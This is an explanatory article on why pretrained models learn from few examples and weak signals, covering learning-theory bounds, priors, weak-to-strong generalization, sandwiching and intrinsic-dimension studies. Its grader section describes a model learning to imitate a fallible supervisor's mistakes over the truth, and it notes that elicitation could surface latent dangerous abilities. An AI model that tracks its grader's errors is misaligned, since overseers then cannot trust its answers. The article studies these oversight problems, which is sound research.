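# Learning from few examples and weak signals in pretrained models

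## What is meant by a small space of generalizations?

Most AI systems that work with language begin as a neural network trained on a very large, general body of text, usually to predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers call this stage pretraining and its product a pretrained model. A pretrained model often needs only a handful of examples to learn a new task, while a network without pretraining needs a great many. One explanation is that pretraining leaves few plausible generalizations, or ways of extending the examples to new cases, so a little evidence is enough to choose among them.

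A developer can supply the examples through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt, and the model learns the task from them without any change to its weights.

### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

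In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. At the time, fine-tuning a model for a task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did no fine-tuning. They put as many worked examples into the prompt as would fit, usually 10 to 100, and called this few-shot learning.

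GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, show how much worked examples helped. Without looking anything up, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example, and 71.2% with the full set of examples. The last score was the best at the time, even against fine-tuned models that also couldn't look anything up. The worked examples were answers to other questions, so they can hardly have supplied the facts. Nearly everything GPT-3 needed was already in its weights, and the examples added about seven points, presumably by making clearer what sort of answer was wanted. GPT-3 did much less well on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

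Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognized tasks from pretraining. They suspected that tasks fell along a spectrum between the two. Translation has to come from pretraining, since nobody can learn French from thirty sentence pairs, but unscrambling words, or using a nonsense word after reading its definition, looked more like learning from scratch.

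Later work has found both task recognition and task learning inside the models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated working out which labels are possible ("positive" and "negative", say) from working out which inputs go with which label. In several open models, including the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, they found that largely distinct sets of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, do these two jobs. The view that the model merely recognizes the task is therefore too simple, though most theory has leaned that way, as Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. Their own analysis still centres on recognition but extends it to long tasks that pretraining never contained, which a model may manage if they break down into steps that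 pretraining did contain.

### Hypotheses and priors

A hypothesis here is one complete rule from inputs to outputs that a learner might adopt, and the hypothesis space is the set of all such rules. Any finite set of examples fits many of them. A lecture on few-shot learning from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who sees a Segway, a scooter and a bicycle and has to find more things of the same kind. Most people would look for things with two wheels. "Things with wheels" fits just as well, but a teacher who meant that would have to show more varied examples. "Things whose names have six or seven letters" also fits, though hardly anyone would think of it.

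People consider that last rule unlikely from the start. A learner's prior is the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the new examples, and a person's prior gives almost no weight to rules about how vehicle names are spelled.

A network with billions of weights can express an astronomical number of rules, but its space of hypotheses can still be effectively small if it prefers some rules to others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with curve fitting. A polynomial with a great many terms can pass through any given set of points in countless ways. Wilson adds a penalty on each term that grows steeply with the term's power. If the points lie on a straight line, the learner picks the straight line, because it fits them with the smallest penalty. If the points bend, the learner picks a curve. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive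 bias because every curve remains possible, whereas a hard restriction removes some hypotheses altogether.

If a pretrained model's space of generalizations is small, it is small in this soft sense. The space still contains strange rules, and enough data can push the model into one of them, but nearly all the weight is on a few of the rules. Wilson is writing about deep learning in general, so it would take separate evidence to show that pretraining in particular concentrates the weight, and that it does so on rules people would find sensible.

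Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that if the right rule is already among a small set, one or a few examples may be enough to identify it. For instance, a correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on what the questioner wants, and a single example could settle which. This is a toy model, with an idealized learner that starts out giving every rule equal weight. It shows how few examples *could* suffice, but leaves open whether real networks are in the same position.

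### A fallible grader and three rules

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers yes/no questions correctly. Each question comes with two short written answers, one for yes and one for no, and a human grader marks the one that seems right. The grader is good but makes mistakes. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the marks.

At least three rules fit most of the marks. The model could give the true answer. It could give the answer the grader would give, mistakes included, which is known as supervisor imitation. Or it could prefer the longer of the two written answers, if it so happens that the longer one is usually right. Four questions are enough to see how these come apart:

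| Question | True answer | Grader's mark | Longer written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | yes | yes | yes |
| Do spiders have six legs? | no | no | no |
| Does sound travel faster in water than in air? | yes | yes | no |
| Is 91 a prime number? | no | yes | no |

The questions about Canberra and spiders fit all three rules. The question about sound counts against the length rule. The last question is about 91, which looks prime but is 7 times 13. The grader mistook it for a prime, so training rewards the grader's answer and treats the true answer as an error.

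A mark is the grader's own answer, so no mark can favour "give the true answer" over "give this grader's answer". As long as the grader's mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn, more marks from the same grader won't change this. If the model ends up truthful anyway, something other than its fit to the marks must be responsible. The obvious candidate is the prior. Perhaps "give the true answer" started with far more weight, and training stopped before a few bad marks could overturn that.

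This assumes that the model already represents the three rules, meaning that it has internal quantities that track whether a statement is true, what a typical person would say, and how long a text is. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the output to one of them. An untrained network has no such quantities, so it has to build a rule from the marks, and it can't learn the capital of Australia from marks on statements about spiders and prime numbers. Of the three rules, length is probably the only one it could learn from a modest number of examples.

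Researchers often use a linear probe to find out whether a model represents something before any fine-tuning. They train this simple classifier on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input) without changing the model. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a sentence is true, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not use it in a new task.

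*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) clearly shows the difference between having a representation and lacking one, using a small artificial world. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalization test mixed the two groups.

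The median network scored 0.89 on new unmixed questions. Scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and networks that never generalized had learned the unmixed task as well as those that did. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into the network, and the mixed score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 0.17. A network without a good internal map of the world still learns a rule that fits its examples, but that rule does not carry over to the mixed questions.

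They also tried a linear probe on the networks before fine-tuning. The tenth of the networks that the probe ranked highest contained 7 of the 15 best generalizers, where chance would give one or two. So the probe has some predictive power, but it missed more than half of the best generalizers. These are also six-layer networks in a world containing only cities, which is quite different from a language model and a question about prime numbers.

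### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may perform equally badly until somebody finds the right prompt or training data.

Cotra (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that this gap was already worth worrying about. Her example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and its responses to some prompts suggested that it could use this information. It seemed to her that GPT-3 could give better advice than a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained to continue text, so it imitated some random internet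 user. She asked how to get the best health advice GPT-3 could give when it had learned more about illness than the people training it understood, and how those people could tell whether they had succeeded.

She contrasted this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Nobody needs to understand its moves to train it, because the rules determine who won. No such rules determine whether health advice is good. She proposed practising with "sandwiching", in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. They then look for a method by which the non-experts can train the model to the standard that the experts would have reached, and the experts check the outcome. One of her examples was translation between English and French, with trainers who are fluent in only one of the two.

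Cotra's argument assumes that GPT-3 had something like a sound body of medical knowledge, which it expressed in the voice of whichever internet user the prompt suggested. If so, there was good advice to elicit. But GPT-3 may instead have learned a mix of true and false things people say about illness, without representing which were true. Then "give the true answer" was not among the rules it already had, so no signal could have selected it, and someone would have had to supply the medical truth from outside. Cotra had suggestive evidence for the first possibility and did not claim more than that.

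Two years later, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a human supervisor doesn't need to teach a very capable model anything, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Their stated intuition was that a model able to write complicated code should also have a good sense of whether the code does what the user asked. They also recognized that a strong model might instead learn the grader's rule from the table and reproduce its supervisor's errors, since it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. To see which happens, they trained large models on labels produced by much smaller ones.

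This matters in practice because people increasingly supervise work they cannot fully check. The standard way to shape a model's behaviour is to reward what human evaluators rate highly, which works well as long as the evaluators can tell good from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer can reliably say whether the code is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest. Donoway and colleagues raise the further concern that elicitation could be misused. If a dangerous ability is latent in a model, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out.

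### Two separate claims

There are really two claims here, and people who find one convincing tend to slide into the other.

The few-examples claim is that a pretrained model needs only a little evidence to pick up a behaviour it already represents. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a strong version of this claim, which is that in many cases a few bits of information in a single example are enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. The weak-signal claim is that flawed or indirect guidance is enough to get a model to do a task it can already do. The guidance might be a fallible grader's marks, a written description of the behaviour, or just a requirement that the model's answers be consistent with one another. Some researchers have used this consistency requirement to search for a model's beliefs without any labels.

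Either claim could hold without the other. Ten marks from an infallible grader might be enough for a model to learn the truth, while ten thousand from a fallible one might lead it to imitate the grader. Another model might need thousands of marks before it settles on anything, but then settle on the truth even though some of the marks are wrong.

A small space does not by itself help with poor labels, either. If the model can easily learn both "give the true answer" and "give the grader's answer", a few questions like the one about 91 may be enough to select imitation, so a small space can make bad examples powerful as well as good ones. The two claims therefore call for different experiments. A test of the few-examples claim would vary the number of examples while keeping the labels correct. A test of the weak-signal claim would vary the errors in the labels while keeping examples plentiful,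 and researchers would need their own true answers to interpret the result.

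## Why does a smaller space of hypotheses need fewer examples?

Each correctly labelled example rules out the hypotheses that get it wrong. If a learner starts with a short list of hypotheses, a few examples will usually rule out all the bad ones. With a long list, some bad hypotheses will fit those few examples by luck, so the learner needs more examples before it can trust whatever is left. Learning theory shows that the number of examples needed grows far more slowly than the length of the list.

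### Counting hypotheses

Suppose a learner has a finite list H of |H| rules, one of which is exactly right. It sees m correctly labeled examples, drawn independently at random from the same source as the cases it will face later, and adopts any rule that fits them all. Since the draw can always be unlucky, a guarantee needs both ε, the largest acceptable error rate for the adopted rule, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the rule's error rate exceeds ε.

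*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, derives the required number of examples in a few lines. Take a single bad rule, meaning one with an error rate above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). The list contains fewer than |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that some bad rule fits every example is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

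m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. As *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) points out, this number is available before anyone has collected data or run the learner.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the adopted rule must be at least 95% accurate with 95% confidence. For this, 102 examples are enough to choose among 8 hypotheses, and about 13,900 are enough for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so each doubling of the hypotheses adds only about 14 examples.

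Even so, 102 examples is a lot for choosing among eight rules, when GPT-3 often managed with a few dozen in its prompt. The bound is pessimistic because it covers wrong rules whose error rates are barely above the tolerated limit. A rule that errs on 6% of inputs can easily fit a few dozen examples perfectly.

A few examples can be enough if the candidates disagree often. Suppose seven wrong rules each differ from the right one on half of all inputs. A random example then rules out any given wrong rule with probability 1/2, so that rule fits all ten of ten random examples with probability 1/1024. The probability that at least one of the seven fits all ten is at most 7/1024, which is below 1%.

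In the grader example from the previous section, the number of examples needed depends heavily on how often the candidate rules disagree. Suppose the developer has correct labels. If the longer written answer is the true one for four questions in five, 14 random questions will rule out the length rule with 95% probability. If the grader is wrong on one question in twenty, ruling out supervisor imitation with the same probability takes 59 random questions. A developer who can choose the questions needs only the one about 91 to separate truth from imitation. In the best case, each question eliminates half the remaining candidates, so three questions are enough to identify one rule among eight. Rules that agree on every training example can't be told apart by adding more such examples.

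### The random-label objection

The obvious objection is that neural networks don't have a short list of hypotheses. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, but replaced every training label with a random one. Because the labels no longer had any relationship to the pictures, they expected training to fail or at least slow down a great deal.

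A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted the random labels on all the training pictures, and training took only modestly longer than usual. It scored 9.8% on new pictures, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels and otherwise the same setup, it also got all the training pictures right, but scored about 86% on new ones. The networks could fit random labels even when the pictures were pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, a network fitted 95% of roughly a million random labels.

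This makes the counting bound useless. If a network can fit any labelling of m pictures in ten classes, it can express at least 10^m rules, so ln|H| is at least 2.3 × m. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is below a figure above 230%. More data doesn't help, because the number of rules the network can fit grows with the data.

Ordinary training can reach many of the rules a network can express, including rules that fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if training could reach only a small set of rules, it would have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them almost perfectly. So a pretrained model's space of generalizations can't be small in the sense of being a short list.

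### Counting weight instead of rules

It can still be small in the soft sense, with nearly all the weight on a few rules. The mathematics needs only one change to accommodate this. The counting argument in effect divides the tolerance δ equally, so that each rule may fit by luck with probability δ/|H|. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) divides it unequally instead. Each rule h has a prior weight P(h), the weights add up to 1, and rule h gets the share δ × P(h). The shares still add up to δ, so the argument goes through as before. If the learner adopts a rule h that fits every example, the guarantee holds once

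m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Researchers call this an Occam bound. If all rules have equal prior weight, P(h) is 1/|H| and the bound reduces to the counting bound. Otherwise, the number of rules doesn't appear in the bound. A rule with a prior weight of 1/8 needs 102 examples, even if the other 7/8 is spread over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ alternatives. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the Occam bound from a single rule to a learner that spreads probability over several.

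| Prior weight of the adopted rule | Examples needed (ε = δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 199 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 337 |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1,835 |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 13,923 |

We can also read the table in bits. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) describes the prior as a code that gives likelier rules shorter names. Writing down a rule h then takes log₂(1/P(h)) bits, whatever the size of the class. At these tolerances, each additional bit requires about 14 more examples.

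There are two conditions. The prior has to be fixed before the learner sees the examples, since otherwise one could put all the weight on whatever rule happened to fit. And the adopted rule has to fit every example. Wilson gives a version without the second condition, in which the true error rate exceeds the error rate on the examples by at most

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This requires many more examples. For a rule with a prior weight of 1/8, bringing that margin down to five percentage points takes about a thousand examples instead of 102. The difference matters for weak supervision, where the developer may not want a rule that fits every label.

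The weighted bound also accounts for the random labels. There are 10^m ways to label m pictures, and the weights have to add up to 1, so no prior can give much weight to more than a tiny fraction of them. The bound is therefore useless for nearly all random labellings, as it should be, because a network trained on them does no better than guessing on new pictures. For natural labels the bound can be informative. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. The prior in such calculations gives more weight to rules that compress into a small file. Similar bounds now exist for language models with billions of parameters.

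### Odds between rules

The bounds say how many examples are enough in the worst case. A Bayesian calculation follows the learner from one example to the next. For any two rules A and B,

odds of A over B after an example = odds before it × (probability of the label if A is right) / (probability of the label if B is right)

If A and B predict the same label, the fraction is 1 and the example changes nothing. If they disagree and the labels are perfect, one example rules out the rule that got it wrong. If labels are sometimes wrong, each disagreement only shifts the odds. For instance, a learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong multiplies the odds in favour of the rule that matched the label by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

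Suppose such a learner initially assigns "give the true answer" a thousand times the weight of "give the grader's answer". Each mistake by the grader multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by 9. After three mistakes, the true-answer hypothesis is still slightly more probable, since 9³ is 729. After four, imitation is more than six times as probable. If the grader is wrong one time in twenty, it makes four mistakes in about 80 marks. A thousand-to-one prior therefore carries only as much weight as three or four informative examples, whether their labels are right or wrong.

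Real networks learn by gradient descent rather than by performing this calculation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on the examples. How well the Bayesian account describes these networks and where the prior comes from are empirical questions.

### Untrained networks prefer simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) investigated both questions in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a setting small enough to measure. Their networks took seven yes/no inputs and gave one yes/no output, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The counting bound would call for 1,835 examples here, but only 128 different ones exist.

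To measure the prior, they set a network's weights at random a hundred million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. A function counts as simple here if the list of its 128 outputs compresses well. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

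Part of the reason is presumably that many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* gives the example of a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Functions that leave much of the network unused should therefore occupy a larger share of the possible settings, and random weights should compute them more often.

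Mingard and colleagues then tested whether networks generalize because of this preference. They weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until each made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random would get half of the test inputs right. On simple targets, the network with the strong preference did far better than that, and weakening the preference made the results considerably worse. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

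Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. That was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast, the complex functions have more total probability than the simple ones. A prior therefore has to favor the right hypotheses strongly enough to offset the number of alternatives.

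Following Bayes' rule, they also multiplied the measured prior by the probability that functions of each complexity would fit the training data. The result closely matched the functions that networks learned through ordinary training, so on this toy problem gradient descent behaves much like the Bayesian learner. On real images, where the full calculation is infeasible, networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions also generalized worse, so the explanation probably applies beyond the toy problem.

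### What pretraining adds

A preference for simple functions can't explain why a language model needs so few examples, because an untrained network has the same preference but can't learn to answer general-knowledge questions from ten examples. Mingard and colleagues themselves say that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that go well beyond simplicity.

Pretraining changes which rules are simple to specify, but not how many rules are possible. "Give the true answer" is a very complicated function of the letters in a question. Written out from scratch, it would have to include every fact that the questions might cover, so its prior weight in an untrained network must be tiny. But if pretraining has already supplied an internal measure of truth, the rule becomes "report that measure", which takes only a few bits to specify. The length rule and the rule "imitate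 a typical person" become simple to specify in the same way.

A pretrained model can serve as the prior, because the prior can be anything fixed in advance, as long as the new examples weren't in the model's pretraining data. The rules it favours don't have to be simple in any absolute sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the counting bound depends only on the size of the class, so a short list of very complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a short list of simple ones. The model learned to favour its rules from a vast amount of pretraining text, so the reduction is only in the examples needed for a new task.

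Earlier work on meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to make it better at learning new ones, had already found this tradeoff. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) contrasts ordinary networks, which can learn almost anything but need a lot of data, with meta-trained networks, which need little data but only on tasks from the domain they were trained on.

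### A learned prior without learned facts

In an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in examples needed comes from general expectations about language and how much from knowledge of particular words and facts. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, separated the two by pretraining a model on data that contained no words from any real language.

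Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a model with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of output from small random programs. The model reads raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each program is a network of 8 to 32 nodes that influence one another according to randomly drawn equations, and it emits one byte per step. Some nodes change at every step and others only now and then, which produces patterns over both short and long stretches, as in real text. The researchers call each program a synthetic language. They drew a new one for every training sequence, so memorizing any one language would not help. The model could improve only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar language from the beginning of a sequence. In Bayesian terms, the best predictor averages the predictions of every language, weighting each by how well it explains the bytes so far.

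They then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. At first it predicted no better than chance, which corresponds to 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The same model predicted source code, piano music and recorded speech better than standard compression programs did, though on DNA it was barely ahead of a very basic one. It never did better than chance on the binary digits of π, because the rule that generates them can't be detected from a stretch of the digits.

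When the model predicted English, all its information about the language came from the prompt. It started with a prior over kinds of structure, so a prior can evidently help a great deal without containing any facts about the subject. Real text still had some indirect influence, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the resulting model predicted natural language.

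The model is not a few-shot learner in the usual sense. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, its predictions were still worse than those of modern language models trained on trillions of words. Given 8,192 worked examples of picking the larger of two three-digit numbers, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. The weighted bound would lead us to expect this. A prior broad enough to cover Korean, piano music and speech puts little weight on any one of them, so the model needs a lot of evidence to settle on the right one. GPT-3 needed only a handful of examples, presumably because it had already learned English, which left much less for the examples to determine.

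### Do people learn from few examples for the same reason?

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich argue that people, the usual standard for learning from little data, also owe this ability to their priors. They note that a child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while a modern language model trains on tens of trillions. They attribute this million-fold gap to the expectations each starts with. They think evolution has given the child expectations about what a language can be, which allow for any human language but are narrow enough that the child can learn one.

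*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to driving. A teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while a self-driving system needs vastly more. But the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so the thirty hours are more like fine-tuning than learning from scratch.

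Experiments with video games offer some support for this. Redrawing a game so that ordinary expectations about ladders, keys and enemies no longer apply makes people play much worse, but it doesn't make the game harder for an algorithm that never had those expectations. Algorithms with built-in notions of objects, agents and goals have also come close to human learning speed on simple games.

People may also have a better learning method. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains differ from today's networks mainly in how they train. Its hypothesis is that the brain is a very large network that learns in large, noisy steps, which make it bad at memorizing but eventually lead it to solutions that generalize well. The synthetic-language model can't settle the question, because it was still far from fluent after 200,000 words. Comparing word counts is also crude, because a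 child learns from sight, touch and conversation as well as from words. Priors seem to account for a good part of human efficiency, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

### Priors on the wrong rule

The bounds hold for any prior, but if the prior gives the right rule less weight than an even split would, the guarantee is weaker than for a learner with no preferences. Mingard and colleagues found a case of this in the parity function, which outputs whether the number of yes inputs is odd. The rule can be stated in one line, but their networks are so weakly biased towards it that they can do worse than guessing on new inputs.

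Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this point against explanations like Wilson's. A weighted bound gives a strong guarantee only when a rule with a high prior weight fits the data, and the theorem doesn't ensure that one will. That depends on the assumption that the prior suits the problem. They add that simplicity is relative, because a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Wilson's answer is that real-world data tend to be compressible and that neural networks share this bias. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim that the mathematics doesn't establish. For pretrained models the assumption is more plausible than usual, since the pretraining text and the new task normally concern the same world. It remains an open question whether the prior favours the rule a developer wants, and how concentrated the prior is in a real model.

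The bounds also define error as disagreement with the labels. If the labels come from the fallible grader, the hypothesis with zero error is the one that always gives the grader's answer. A developer who collects enough marks and finds a rule that fits them all gets a guarantee that the model will agree with the grader on nearly all new questions, including ones the grader gets wrong.

Finally, the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it would not have covered the mixed questions about cities on which Yang and Park's small networks did badly.

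## How small is the space in a real pretrained model?

Mingard and colleagues could estimate the weight of each rule by sampling because their networks had only seven inputs. Nobody can do that for a language model. Researchers instead measure how much it takes to get a pretrained model to behave in a new way. If it takes only a few adjustable numbers, a short program or a handful of examples in the prompt, the new behaviour was presumably close to what the model would have done anyway.

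### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning normally adjusts every weight, which in a language model means hundreds of millions or billions of numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers the job really takes. Their method has four steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained weights.
2. Choose a small number d, and draw a fixed random projection that converts any list of d numbers into a change to every weight in the model.
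3. Set the d numbers to zero, so that the model starts exactly as pretraining left it, and train only those d numbers.
4. Repeat with other values of d to find the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

The new weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers), where P is the projection. The task's intrinsic dimension for that model is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 76.5%.

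The projection is chosen at random, without regard to the task. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a given point will almost certainly miss a thin wire, but it will hit a wall that extends far enough. The larger the set of good solutions, the fewer random directions it takes to reach one. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that there are many good settings of the weights around the pretrained ones.

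Aghajanyan and colleagues tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that predate GPT-3. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. The other was to make the same judgment about two questions, with about 363,000 examples.

| Model | Intrinsic dimension, same meaning | Intrinsic dimension, same question |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
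| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model needs fewer numbers in every comparison, even though it has more weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend across a wide range of published models, although those models also differed in their training.

To see what pretraining contributes, they pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, even though pretraining included none of these tasks. Throughout pretraining, it was lower for easy tasks, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, than for hard ones. Versions of the model with a lower intrinsic dimension also did better on new examples. This correlation is weak evidence that the low dimension itself helps, because longer pretraining could both lower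 the dimension and improve performance.

The 90% target is also more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes/no task, the target is 76.5%, which is only about three quarters of the improvement over the 50% from guessing. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, uses a stricter measure, the share of the gap closed between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap, but closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands. The apparent size of the space evidently depends a great deal on how much of the final performance one wants.

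### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

The most extreme result so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. Training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) brought the model to 91% accuracy, and training 120 brought it to 95%.

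It is hard to tell how much of the 91% came from the training, because Morris and colleagues put the untrained model at 76% in one place and at 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study, in another. The gain could be 15 points or about 3. Their results on six maths tests, most of them harder, are more informative. The average score rose from 40.3% without training to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

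This model had already been through instruction tuning, which is training after pretraining that teaches a model to follow requests, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the result. Its training data may also have included similar problems. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance, and all the experiments were on maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and training mostly changed the style, for example by making the model write longer solutions.

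The training signal also mattered. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to reproduce worked solutions, 13 numbers brought it to only 83% and 120 numbers to 84%. Matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Their explanation is that the model must learn to reproduce all the incidental wording in a worked solution, whereas a reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is relevant to the task. If this is right, the number of parameters a task needs depends partly on the training method, so it doesn't directly measure the size of the hypothesis space.

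### Parameters and bits

An update with few parameters can still contain many bits, since a single number with enough digits could encode an entire library. To bound the information in an update, we need to know both the number of parameters and their precision. The 13 numbers had 16 bits each, so they held at most 208 bits. RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers would come to about 6,600 bits at the usual 32-bit precision.

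In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained 3,984 numbers in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, then rounded each number to one of five values. Each rounded number takes 2.3 bits to store, or less if one value is much more common than the rest. The complete update came to 3,426 bits for programming and 7,987 bits for writing database queries.

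With updates this short, the prior-weighted bound from the previous section guaranteed an accuracy only 6 to 11 points below what Zhu and colleagues measured. But a guarantee this close required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million problems per subject. Although an update of a kilobyte or less is tiny compared with the model, it is much too large for the bound to explain learning from a dozen examples.

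An update that changes every weight can still contain little information. Full fine-tuning of SmolLM3 changes all 3 billion of its weights. But anyone who has the pretrained model can reproduce those changes from the training data and procedure, and the GSM8K training data take up only about 30 million bits, or a hundredth of a bit per weight.

### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a general measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights.

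No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers built short ones in several ways and kept the best. A program could contain a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of trained numbers to add to the model. The compression used the model itself, so text that the model predicted well took few bits. Standard software libraries didn't count towards a program's length.

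On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is about as much data as a short paragraph of text. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and trained numbers among the longest.

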